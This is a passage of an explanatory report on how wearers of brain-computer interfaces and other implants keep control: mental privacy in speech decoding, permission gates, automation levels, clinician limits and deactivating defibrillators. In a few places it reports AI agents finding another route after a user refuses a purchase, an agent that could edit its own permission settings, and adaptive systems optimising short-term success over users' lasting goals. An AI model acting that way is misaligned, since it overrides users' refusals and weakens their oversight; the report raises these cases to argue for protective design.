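The averages for attempted and inner speech are points in a space with one axis for each of 128 measurements, and the motor-intent direction runs from one to the other. A new reading's position along that direction indicates whether the person is trying to speak or only imagining it. The distance between attempted and inner speech was at least comparable to the distance between different words. When the researchers removed this direction from the data, the classifier still identified the words about as well, but it misclassified inner speech as attempted speech more often. The signal was also present in a man who could move only his eyes, so it doesn't depend on visible movement.

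In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) argue that the privacy risk of a speech decoder depends on whether the signals it uses carry an intention to communicate. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, a reply to their article, summarises them as saying that motor signals accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, while the signals for meaning are active whether or not the person wants to say anything. Kunz and colleagues' results complicate this, because inner speech also appears in the motor cortex, so placing the electrodes there keeps thoughts private only if the decoder also uses the difference between attempted and imagined speech. Willett's team is interested in recording inner speech from areas associated with language or hearing, where it might be clearer. If the motor-intent signal is weaker in those areas, better decoding will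 come with less natural protection for private thoughts.

### Training the decoder to ignore thoughts

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first is for BCIs that decode attempted speech. They trained the neural network on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes, as usual, and added inner-speech sentences labelled only as silence. The network then decoded attempted speech about as well as before and effectively ignored inner speech, where any output other than silence counted as a failure.

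But it was done offline, on recordings, and the inner speech was prompted sentences built from 50 words, which may not resemble stray thoughts. Attempted and inner speech were also recorded in separate blocks, so the network might partly have learned to tell the blocks apart. Still, this safeguard is the more promising of the two for someone who can manage attempted speech, because the user doesn't have to do anything to make it work, and an earlier attempted-speech BCI had already produced few false outputs without it.

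The first safeguard gives up the ease of inner speech. The second keeps that ease but holds back all output until the user silently says a keyword. The researchers chose "chittychittybangbang" because it is distinctive and rarely comes up in conversation. T12 tested the safeguard live in one session, silently saying each of 40 sentences once with the keyword in front and once without. The BCI correctly produced or withheld output 98.75% of the time.

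### What one error in 80 allows

That figure means 79 correct trials out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.23% to 99.97%. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man known as T15, also a participant in Kunz and colleagues' study, who used an attempted-speech BCI for nearly two years and averaged about 410 sentences on each day he used it. At 400 sentences a day at home, the measured error rate of 1.25% would give five errors a day. Across the confidence interval, the rate would range from one error every eight days to 27 a day.

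Some of those errors would be missed unlocks, after which the user only has to repeat the keyword. A false unlock is worse because it can reveal a private thought. Only 40 of the trials tested for false unlocks, and even if the BCI made none in those 40, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. People may also say far more to themselves than aloud, and, as with stop detectors, errors add up over a day even when the error rate is small.

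The test also differed from daily life in how often the keyword came up. The researchers set the language model to treat the keyword as equally likely to be present or absent, which matched the test. At home most silent sentences wouldn't begin with it, so a maker could require stronger evidence before unlocking, though the device would then miss more real attempts to unlock it. The test also didn't cover whether the device might unlock when someone else says the keyword aloud, which is a possibility because hearing or reading a word produces brain activity similar to thinking it.

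Decoding was also poor once T12 had unlocked the BCI, with a word error rate of about 43% on a 50-word vocabulary, compared with 24% in her earlier session without a keyword.

Kunz and colleagues describe the keyword as a way to lock and unlock the system, but they did not test a command for locking it again. The system was locked at the start of each trial, and the timing of the experiment determined when the sentence was over. At home, the system would need another way to detect the end of a sentence. It could wait for a pause, but people often move from one thought to the next without pausing. If it failed to lock, private thoughts would be exposed until the user noticed, so the safer design is probably to lock automatically after each sentence and stay unlocked longer only when the user requests it.

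### Several kinds of silence at home

T15's home system decodes attempted speech, so he can keep it silent by not trying to talk. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that runs all the time. When it detects attempted speech, the words appear on a screen as T15 produces them. He ends the sentence by selecting "Done" or waiting six seconds, and can then correct it, have the computer read it aloud or paste it into a program on his own computer.

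The user can keep the system quiet in several ways, but each leaves part of it running. This report infers, from how the system works, what continues when he disables speech detection.

| What the user or carer does | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't choose to play the sentence | The voice | Words still appear on the screen |
| Turns on privacy mode | Saving of data | Decoding, text and voice |
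| Disables speech detection | Turning speech into words | Recording, and control of the cursor |
| Disconnects the equipment | All recording | Nothing, until a carer reconnects it |

Switching off the voice gives T15 only partial privacy, because a person sitting next to him can still read a sentence that he decides not to play. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends that users make separate choices about text and audio, and about attempted and silent speech.

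Some of these controls were added only after T15 had been using the system without researchers present for about six months. The supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) dates privacy mode to day 462 after surgery and the option to disable speech detection to day 484. On day 561, the team added an animation that shows when the decoder is detecting speech, so he has a chance to notice if it responds when he isn't talking.

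Disconnecting the equipment works for T15 because the implant's wires pass through the skin. Newer implants have no external wires to disconnect. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in live conversation. The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer. To cut it off from outside, someone has to turn off the receiver or the computer, and the user needs a reliable way to see that it is off.

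### Whether something is said, and how

Users need to control more than whether the implant stays silent. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish executory control, over whether something is said and what, from guidance control, the ability to shape the words along the way. They add a veto over speech that has already started.

Maslen and Rainey argue that guidance matters more for speech than for movement. Someone who tells a brain-controlled wheelchair to cross the room may not care which path it takes. A speaker usually cares about the wording, but often starts a sentence before choosing it. Maslen and Rainey say such speakers have "hazy intentions". They may know that they want to disagree politely, but discover the words only as they talk. This makes it hard to say whether a BCI decoded the sentence correctly, because the speaker had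 no finished sentence in mind to compare it with.

For this reason they propose a different test. The words belong to the user if, knowing that the device had influenced them, the user would endorse them on reflection, either because they fit the user's character or for other reasons the user could give. A user can still bear some responsibility for words that fail this test. Someone who knows that the BCI sometimes picks up stray thoughts and uses it anyway at a funeral may be to blame for letting an insult out, but not for its content.

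### Checking the draft or keeping up the conversation

Maslen and Rainey compare speech BCIs with predictive text on a phone, which may suggest the wrong word but sends nothing until the person presses send. They expected continuous speech BCIs to lack this drafting stage. T15's system has one, because it produces the voice only after the sentence is finished.

The drafting stage slows the user down. T15 averages 56 words a minute, so a ten-word sentence takes him about 11 seconds, and waiting out the six-second timeout adds more than half of that again. The software also typically takes just over a second to settle on its final wording for a sentence of under 20 words, and about five seconds for a longer one. According to Sankaran and Chiong, ordinary speech runs at 150 to 200 words a minute, and prospective users highly value speed and direct conversation. A delay can make someone miss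 their turn in an argument or spoil a joke, even if it would hardly matter in an email.

In the supplement, T15 reports that he turns off the sentence-rating step three or four times a week, sometimes because he has moved too far from the eye tracker and sometimes so that he can talk quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences. A draft stage that the user can skip seems a better default than forcing a review every time or offering none.

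Without a draft, the user has to catch mistakes while the voice is already speaking. If it takes half a second to notice a wrong word and another second to hold one's gaze on a stop button, a voice speaking at 150 words a minute will say nearly four more words before it stops. A veto can cut off the rest of the sentence, but the listener has already heard the beginning. Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) note in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* that if the voice follows closely behind the user's attempts to speak, the user may already be on the next sentence when the mistake comes out, and then has to talk and correct at once. A button that bypasses the decoder and plays a fixed phrase, such as "that came out wrong", might help more than a faster veto.

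### When the language model picks the word

A language model can also change what the user meant. Suppose someone tries to say "I'd like a pear". The brain signals favour "pear" over "beer" by 3 to 1, but the language model treats "beer" as ten times as likely after "I'd like a". Multiplying the two gives

odds of "beer" = 1/3 × 10 ≈ 3.3 to 1,

and the BCI orders a beer. (The figures are invented.) The counting experiment shows how much the model matters in practice, since similar recordings produced number after number with one language model and hardly any with another.

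Writers on ethics worry that a speech implant will gradually speak for its user. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) describes this as a question of "who said what". Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that users might accept a sentence that is nearly right and then come to believe it was what they had meant. They also report an interview study by Klein and colleagues in which potential users wanted a model that let them sound like themselves, especially with people close to them, but feared that a personalised one could "reveal too much". The stakes are higher if the sentence gives consent to treatment, because wording that a model predicts is a poor substitute for a clear answer from the user.

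Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues reply, following earlier work by Sankaran and others, that decoding from brain signals alone is still too unreliable. Without a language model, more of the output would be wrong, so users would have less control over what they say. In the example, most people who seem to be asking for either a pear or a beer may well want the beer, and in those cases the model corrects a noisy signal. This reply seems right but incomplete. The model helps with predictable sentences but interferes with unusual ones, so its average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it serves someone with an odd sense of humour.

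T15's experience fits this. His BCI got more than 99% of words right when he repeated prompted sentences aloud. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. He thinks most of the completely wrong ones come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". When he opens the correction screen, he can usually fix a word or two, but he gets the whole sentence right only 30% to 40% of the time.

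The correction screen does give him some guidance control. In its current form, it offers whole alternative sentences first, then replacements for single words, and finally an on-screen keyboard for anything the software didn't suggest. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) also recommends well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, which could mark the words where the language model had outweighed the brain signal. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite a proposal to let users adjust how much weight the model gets. A user might turn it up for small talk and down for a poem. T15's system also gained a filter for bad words, and users should choose that kind of setting themselves.

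T15 has noticed that sentences of three words or fewer are decoded less accurately, because the language model has less context. "No", "stop" and "that hurts" are all within that length, so a speech BCI should give its user a separate button or signal for them.

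## Which actions should the system take only with permission?

T15's speech BCI automatically turns his attempted speech into text, but it reads a sentence aloud only if he chooses to play it. One device can therefore need permission for some actions and not for others. If he had to approve every word, he could hardly hold a conversation.

### Levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles with a computer. The best-known version of their scale has ten levels, which grade how much the computer does without a person. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to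 veto the action first. At levels 7 to 9 it acts by itself and then informs the person always (7), only if asked (8) or only if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts by itself and ignores the person.

A single level of automation can't fully describe a system, because some parts of its work may be more automated than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide that work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision, each with its own level of automation. They propose judging a design mainly by its effects on people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors.

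When adaptation is on, a Percept runs all four stages without the wearer, from recording the brain signal to delivering the new current. Another stimulator could automate only the first two stages and suggest a change for the wearer to make. A wearer couldn't make changes several times a second, but this might work for a level that needs adjusting twice a day. Separating the stages also lets a wearer allow a device to record something without allowing it to act on the recording.

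### Four gates

The ten-level scale describes one decision at a time, but an implant may make thousands a day. Permission gating, the rules on which actions a system may take alone, must therefore also include permissions that stay in force across many decisions. Four gates cover most cases.

| Gate | What the device does | If the wearer doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Proposes an action and waits | No action |
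| Act unless vetoed | Announces an action and allows time to cancel it | The action goes ahead |
| Act within agreed limits | Acts at once, within limits that people set earlier | The action goes ahead |
| Never act | Leaves the action to a person | No action |

Designers of software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, use similar rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo it. The system blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person. For a device on the body, it also matters how much time is available, how confident the device is, how burdensome it is to answer and who could get hurt.

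These can go into a rough calculation. Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong or unwanted, *H* the harm it would then do after any attempt to undo it, *D* the harm from waiting for an answer, and *c* the effort of answering. If the wearer always answers correctly, the average costs are

Acting at once: *q* × *H*

Asking first: *c* + *D*

The device should ask when *q* × *H* is larger. This resembles the off-switch game, with the delay and the effort added.

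Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotic arm is wrong 5% of the time, spilling a hot drink counts as a harm of 100, and having to answer a question counts as a harm of 1. Acting without asking has an expected harm of 5, which is more than 1, so the arm should ask. If the cup is empty and the harm of a mistake is only 4, the expected harm falls to 0.2, so the arm should act without asking.

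A veto falls somewhere in between. Its cost is

(1 − *v*) × *q* × *H* + *w*,

where *v* is the share of wrong actions that the wearer cancels in time and *w* is the cost of watching and waiting. With *w* at 0.3, a wearer who catches 95% of the hot-drink errors brings the cost down to 0.55, which is better than asking. A wearer who catches 80% brings it to 1.3, which is worse. So two people with the same arm may need different gates, and someone whose eye movements sometimes miss the time limit should have the arm ask.

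One long conversation to agree on limits can cover many small actions. A "never act" limit suits actions that the wearer's permission can't justify, such as swinging a kettle over a guest's lap, and actions that would weaken the wearer's later control, such as a device raising its own limits.

| | Defibrillator shock | Small insulin change | Lifting a hot drink | Purchase by a software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
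| Time available | Seconds | Minutes | As long as the wearer likes | Usually hours |
| Can it be undone? | No | No, but sugar can counteract it | Not after a spill | Often, by cancelling or returning |
| Main source of doubt | Harmless fast rhythms, faulty leads | Sensor errors | Misread commands, poor grip | Misread or vague requests |
| Who bears the harm? | Wearer | Wearer | Wearer and people nearby | Wearer, or whoever shares the account |
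| Burden of asking | Wearer may be unconscious | Up to 288 questions a day | One question per drink | One answer through the BCI |

### Why a defibrillator can't ask

In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the person passes out within about ten seconds. An ICD needs several seconds to confirm the rhythm and charge its capacitor, so the wearer would often be unconscious by the time it asked permission to give a shock. If the device took silence as refusal, it would withhold the shock from the people who need it. Waiting for an answer and then giving the shock anyway would only delay treatment.

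The wearer therefore has to give consent earlier, when agreeing to the implant and at later check-ups. The wearer and clinician can discuss which heart rates should trigger treatment, how long the device should wait in case the rhythm corrects itself, whether it should try painless pacing before a shock, and when the wearer would want the shocks turned off.

One kind of defibrillator, the LifeVest, lets the wearer hold off a shock. Worn under the clothes, it sounds an alarm before it delivers a shock, and a conscious wearer can delay the shock by holding down two buttons. Someone who faints lets go and is shocked, so the buttons serve to check consciousness as much as to get permission. An implant could use the same method for slower rhythms that leave the wearer awake, but only if the wearer always had a control within reach.

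### Insulin, a hot drink and the shopping

A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, 96 of them during an eight-hour night. Nobody could approve each dose, so agreed limits are the only practical way to control small adjustments. A limit on each dose isn't enough, because a pump allowed to add up to 0.3 units every five minutes can add 3.6 units in an hour. In someone whose glucose falls by 2.5 mmol/L per unit, that would eventually lower it by 9 mmol/L. The pump also needs a limit on the total over several hours, and a tighter one when the sensor readings look doubtful.

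Withholding insulin for a short time is easier to correct than delivering too much, so the pump can have more freedom to suspend delivery than to increase it. A large mealtime dose is a good time to ask for permission, because the wearer is awake, knows what they are eating, and has to answer only a few times a day.

A robotic arm can serve the hot drink in stages. It can move towards the cup within agreed limits on speed and distance, and close its grip unless the wearer vetoes it. It should ask before lifting the cup and again before tilting it towards the wearer's mouth. If the wearer vetoes after that point, the arm should hold the cup level.

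Suppose the wearer asks a software agent, through a BCI, to order groceries. Asking for permission delays nothing important. If 10% of the agent's proposed purchases are wrong and the BCI reads yes or no correctly 95% of the time, asking cuts wrong purchases from 10% to 0.5% of proposals but also blocks 4.5% that the wearer wanted. This is worthwhile because the wearer can request a blocked purchase again. The agent could place the weekly order from a known shop without asking, within limits on both the order and the monthly total. It should ask before using a new shop or spending an unusual amount.

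"Act unless vetoed" is a poor rule for purchases, even with a long veto window, because the BCI may be asleep or out of calibration when the notice appears. The system should wait if the wearer can't respond to a purchase notice, although with the LifeVest the wearer's inability to respond is a reason to act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that an agent pause if nobody answers.

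The wearer also needs to be able to specify how much a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request. If the wearer refuses the purchase of a £90 blender, the agent might find the same blender in another shop, so the wearer needs separate answers for "not from there" and "don't buy this at all".

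### What happens when the robot does more

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) is one of the few experiments to compare several levels of automation in the same task. Researchers at the Tokyo company Araya asked 30 healthy adults, in 15 pairs, to serve themselves food and drink with two robots in a simulated kitchen. Participants chose actions by imagining movements, which scalp electrodes detected. In the two less automated modes, they also used their eyes to steer the robot and select objects. Each pair tried all three modes in random order and had ten minutes for each task.

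| Mode | What participants controlled | Pairs that succeeded | Average task time | Average time giving commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | Driving, objects and actions | 2 of 15 | 483 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | Destinations, objects and actions | 12 of 15 | 425 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | Only the choice of food and drink | 10 of 15 | 151 seconds | 17 seconds |

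Full automation involved much less workload than either of the other modes, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants generally preferred full automation for routine tasks, though they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. The paper presents shared autonomy as more reliable and better for the sense of agency (the feeling of controlling what happens), but the evidence for both claims is weak. The difference in reliability was two pairs out of 15. Agency ratings varied across the three modes (p = 0.046), but no two modes differed significantly. The comparison closest to significance favored shared autonomy over full automation (p = 0.065).

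The modes also differed in ways other than the amount of control. Participants selected items with brain signals alone in full automation, but with the more dependable eye tracker in shared autonomy. After a failed grasp, the robot kept trying in full automation, tried once more in shared autonomy, and otherwise waited for new commands. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore compares three whole designs. It can't show how much permission is best.

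Its cancel command is revealing. When the system had picked one of two actions, the participant could clench their jaw to reject it, but the robot then carried out the other action. There was no way to refuse both. In tests on recordings, the system read brain signals correctly 59% of the time and jaw signals 96% of the time. If participants always clenched when the choice was wrong and never when it was right, and the system read both cases equally well, the robot would do the right thing in

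0.59 × 0.96 + 0.41 × 0.96 = 0.96

of choices. The accuracy of the brain decoder drops out. With a decoder that guessed at random, the result would be the same, since the jaw would be making the decision.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, varied the amount of help more cleanly. Their 24 participants steered a real robotic arm towards objects with a joystick, while the software mixed in its own command:

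output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command.

α set how much the robot controlled the arm's direction, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. Even at α = 1, the arm moved only while the user was working the joystick, so the user could stop it by letting go. Participants rated their control at five values of α, and their ratings fell as α rose. Paths to the object were shorter when the robot did more, and ratings of control were higher on the longer paths (a correlation of 0.52). In some trials with a high α, however, the path was nearly ideal and the participant's rating of control was neutral or better.

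When participants could set α themselves with a dial, they mostly left it alone. The dial started at 0.5, and the average setting stayed at or near that value in 54% of 192 trials. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't touch the dial during the task. Collier and colleagues think that turning a dial while steering was too much work for many people, and that the starting value may have biased them. A device's default level of help will therefore probably be the level most wearers use.

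Neither study tested people with disabilities, whose priorities may differ. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm over three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but those who steered the arm themselves were more satisfied at the end. In a study of robot-assisted feeding, people with impaired mobility also tended to prefer modes that took more effort and gave them more control. So the enthusiasm of Araya's healthy volunteers for full automation is weak evidence of what a person with paralysis would choose.

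Help from a computer doesn't always reduce a person's sense of control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people aim a mouse. An indirect measure of agency fell with medium and high help, but not with mild help. According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, help can also speed up a person's response without a significant loss of agency if it arrives about when they would have reacted anyway. A powered hand that tightens its grip on a slipping glass might therefore feel like the wearer's own reflex.

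But people can also feel in control when they aren't. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which participants used two keys to move a dot to a target. In one condition, the computer secretly prevented the dot from moving away from the target. Participants did better and reported more control, although some of their key presses no longer had an effect. So a questionnaire about control can't replace a record of what the wearer commanded and what the device did.

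### Better scores, less control

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, turns this into a general warning about BCIs that use AI to complete words or smooth movements. If the AI does most of the work of guiding an arm to a cup, the success rate rises while the user's control may shrink. Nagarajan calls one form of this problem neuroadaptive overfitting. It occurs when a device keeps adapting its help to short-term signs of success, such as less effort or quick acceptance, and drifts away from what the user wants in the long run. In symbols,

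Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0,

where *P* is immediate performance and *G* is a lasting goal that the researchers specified beforehand, such as the user's control or recovery. A device with a fixed but excessive level of help doesn't meet this definition, and Nagarajan calls that over-assistance.

Under the proposed remedy, the device helps quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake. When the device is less certain, it shows alternatives, restricts its actions or asks for a simple confirmation. When a mistake could be serious, it asks for explicit confirmation, holds back or returns control to the user. The choice also depends on the user's fatigue and on goals set by the user or clinician. In rehabilitation, for instance, a user may need to struggle a little to relearn a movement.

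The article presents no new data and gives no thresholds for switching between modes, so nobody yet knows whether such a device would work better. Its advice on reporting is already useful. Nagarajan wants studies to state when the device acted alone, asked the user or gave back control, along with measures such as the level of assistance and how often users overrode it. Nagarajan also recommends comparing different kinds of help on the same decoded brain signals and testing users with the help reduced.

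Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update raises a user's success at picking up cups from 80% to 90%. Meanwhile, the average α has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, and the user's success with the help turned off has fallen from 60% to 45%. The software has taken over more of the task and the user has lost some skill, but the rise to 90% would look like better decoding. This may be a fair trade-off for someone who only wants a drink, but they should know about it.

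A falling override rate can mean that the arm is making fewer mistakes or that it is moving too fast for the user to intervene, so studies should also count failed attempts to override it.

### Limits that clinicians set

For a brain stimulator, clinicians set most of the agreed limits. In the ADAPT-PD trial, they first looked for the highest and lowest currents that worked without side effects (*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*). They tested each participant off medication and then, usually the next day, on it. The initial range was therefore based on a day or two of testing, though clinicians could adjust it in the following weeks.

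A range that is too narrow can leave the wearer without enough treatment. *Remote Programming in Patients With Parkinson's Disease After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 27 patients whose clinicians adjusted their stimulators over the internet. Five had poorly controlled symptoms because a limit stopped them from raising the voltage. Changing the limit remotely took 15 minutes. Clinicians widened the permitted range for 15 patients. The limits have a purpose, since four of the 27 developed mild involuntary movements after reprogramming, which went away within a week. A button next to the arrow that has reached its limit would let the wearer request a wider range without waiting for the next appointment.

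Many wearers don't want to choose the settings themselves. *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. The patients came to want less control over the stimulation, though the researchers had expected them to want more. Among the 39 with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 49% to 31%, while the share who gave reasons for wanting no control rose from 54% to 77%; some gave both. The patients also felt more in control of their lives overall. Many said they trusted the clinical team, and some worried about harming themselves by changing the settings.

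These people had continuous stimulators that they could only turn on or off, so they had never tried the kind of control they were giving up. Several who had described an on/off switch as no control before surgery later called it primary control. Merner and colleagues caution that wishes may change again as the disease progresses. The findings support leaving the settings to the clinic by default and asking wearers again later, more than they support locking the controls.

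People may feel more strongly about devices that adjust themselves. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 57% of participating researchers raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought that patients might mind automatic changes to their mood more than to a tremor, because mood is closer to their sense of who they are. Although this was one researcher's guess, it is a reason to discuss the limits of a psychiatric implant especially carefully.

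A sensible rule for most stimulators would let the wearer narrow the device's range around a fallback level that the clinician has recently checked, but require the clinician's agreement to widen the range. The wearer could then restrict the device without an appointment.

### When people stop reading the questions

Each extra request for permission makes the others less useful. Suppose a wearer has the energy to consider ten requests a day properly, and five of the device's actions each day are risky. If the device asks about ten actions, including the five risky ones, the wearer considers them all. If it asks about 100 and the wearer considers ten at random, they will consider only one risky action every two days, on average, and approve the rest without considering them.

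Users of software agents already behave somewhat like this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and some users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. A programmer can answer a prompt with a glance and a click, but a BCI user may need several seconds of concentration for each answer, so fatigue could set in sooner.

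A permission prompt works better as a short question about consequences than as a technical one. A wearer can judge "Raise stimulation on the left side for two hours?" but not "Apply profile B?" *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts that described each action without recommending approval, to avoid encouraging automatic acceptance. On a medical device, a large green "yes" beside a small grey "no" would amount to a recommendation.

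A device can ask fewer questions by learning from earlier answers, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to get on with the work. After a wearer has approved the same action 20 times, the device could instead ask separately, at a quiet moment, whether to make the permission permanent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents, found that the commercial agents tended to offer either constant requests or an AI safeguard that users couldn't always control. Limits that the wearer can read and change avoid both problems.

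### Permissions that grow after an update

A software update can widen a permission without changing its wording. Suppose a wearer allows a robotic arm to "move objects on the table" when its software recognises only cups and plates. If an update enables it to recognise knives and kettles, the same permission covers far more dangerous actions. An update can also reset a limit to the factory value or switch on a new function by default. Most of Collier's participants left the dial near where they found it, so many wearers would probably leave a new default in place.

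An update should keep the wearer's existing permissions and not change what they cover. Any new ability should be set to "ask first" or "never act" until the wearer, and where necessary the clinician, agrees to more. A robotic arm, for example, could list the change in a sentence, such as "can now pick up kettles", and keep the previous settings so that the wearer can go back to them. A repair for a dangerous fault may need to be installed quickly, which is a reason to release it separately from new abilities.

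The device's adaptive software should be able to read its own permission limits but, as with the stop command, not change them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running AI agents on scientific computing tasks, lets an agent edit files freely within the user's project by default. It requires approval for changes elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because the agent could otherwise alter its own permission settings, but an autopilot setting removes the need for approval.

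## Should the wearer always have the last word?

Permissions determine what a device may do on its own, but not who decides when the wearer wants it off and a clinician thinks that would be a mistake. For the ICD, doctors largely agree that a patient who is capable of making the decision may have the shocks turned off, even if they die sooner as a result.

### Turning off the shocks

An ICD can keep shocking someone who is dying of something else. *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, by Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, describes a man whose device fired 12 times in one night. Staff adjusted it and sent him home, but it started firing again the next day. The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, endorsed the statement in 2010.

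The argument starts from informed consent. A patient who may refuse a treatment may also ask clinicians to stop it later, because the right belongs to the patient and is the same for every treatment. The right applies whether or not the patient is terminally ill. When a patient can no longer decide, their legal representative has the same right. A clinician who continues a treatment after a refusal commits battery, even with good motives.

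Some clinicians worry that turning off the device amounts to assisted suicide or euthanasia. Lampert and colleagues argue that it differs from both because the clinician intends to remove an unwanted treatment, not to end a life, and the patient dies of the underlying disease, not of anything the clinician provided. The US Supreme Court has drawn the same distinction. A clinician who personally objects doesn't have to turn off the device, but must not abandon the patient and should bring in a colleague who will.

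The European counterpart, *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, concentrates more narrowly on ICDs in people with an irreversible or terminal illness.

### Is a pacemaker different?

Doctors are less comfortable turning off pacemakers than ICDs. An ICD acts only now and then, so turning off its shocks may change nothing for months. Someone who depends on a pacemaker may die soon after it stops. The pacemaker may also have been in the patient's body for years, and it does something the heart can no longer do, whereas a shock restores the heart's own rhythm.

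Lampert and colleagues answer by comparing pacemakers with other treatments. Doctors accept that patients may stop a ventilator, which also works continuously, and dialysis or tube feeding, which can also go on for a long time. Whether the machine sits inside or outside the body makes no ethical or legal difference. Pacemakers take over a lost function, but so does dialysis, so this is also a weak reason to treat them differently.

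This reply is convincing about the patient's right, but a patient who asks for a quick, natural death may not get one. Portig, Hofacker and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, explain that the heart normally produces a backup rhythm after pacing stops. Depending on how soon it appears, the patient may die, suffer brain damage or be left with severe symptoms of heart failure. The clinician therefore needs to explain these possible outcomes and have treatment for the symptoms ready.

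Portig and colleagues surveyed 247 hospital cardiologists in Germany. Asked in general terms, 84% thought it possible and right to grant a patient's wish to turn off a pacemaker. They were more hesitant about three specific patients, all of whom depended on their pacemakers, understood the consequences and firmly wanted them turned off.

| Patient | Cardiologists who would turn the pacemaker off |
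|---|---|
| Aged 85, expected to die within hours or days | 61% |
| Aged 60, with pancreatic cancer and about three months to live | 28% |
| Aged 75, fairly healthy, whose living will rejects life-sustaining devices from that age | 14% |

Under Lampert and colleagues' principles, all three patients have the same right. But only about one in seven of the cardiologists surveyed would agree to the third patient's request. Portig and colleagues find this reluctance understandable in his case, because he may really be asking for help to die, and they would want to hear his reasons first. Of all the respondents, 43% thought that turning off the pacemaker of someone who depends on it could be unlawful assistance in dying.

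*Comprehensive care for people living with heart failure* recommends leaving on pacing that prevents symptoms and that the patient doesn't notice, and stopping painful, futile shocks if the patient consents. This is sensible advice for most dying patients, but it doesn't authorize a doctor to keep pacing someone who refuses it.

### How many people die with the shocks still on

al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, reviewed the records of 1,606 ICD patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had turned off the shocks for 42% of them. The share rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but most of the rise came before 2015.

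The 42% includes people who died suddenly, when nobody could have planned ahead. Without them and the people whose cause of death was unknown, the figure is 641 out of 1,287, or about half. It was 59% for people who died of cancer and 45% for those who died of heart failure, which takes a less predictable course. Many deactivations also came very late, with a third on the last day of life and only about a quarter more than a month before death. Other countries may do worse, since staff in the Netherlands can reach most patients' homes at fairly short notice.

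Nobody knows exactly how many dying patients receive shocks from their ICDs, because hospitals rarely read out the device after death. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* (Stoevelaar and colleagues, 2020) cites a Dutch study in which 9% of patients had shocks in their last month. Lampert and colleagues give 20% for the last weeks. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* (Stoevelaar and colleagues, 2019) gives the highest figure, up to 33% in the last 24 hours among people who don't die suddenly. Al Jaff and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which researchers removed the devices after death and found that 35% of the patients had had a dangerous fast rhythm in their last hour. Most of those patients had received their ICD because they had already survived such a rhythm, so their risk was probably higher than average.

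### The clinician has the programmer

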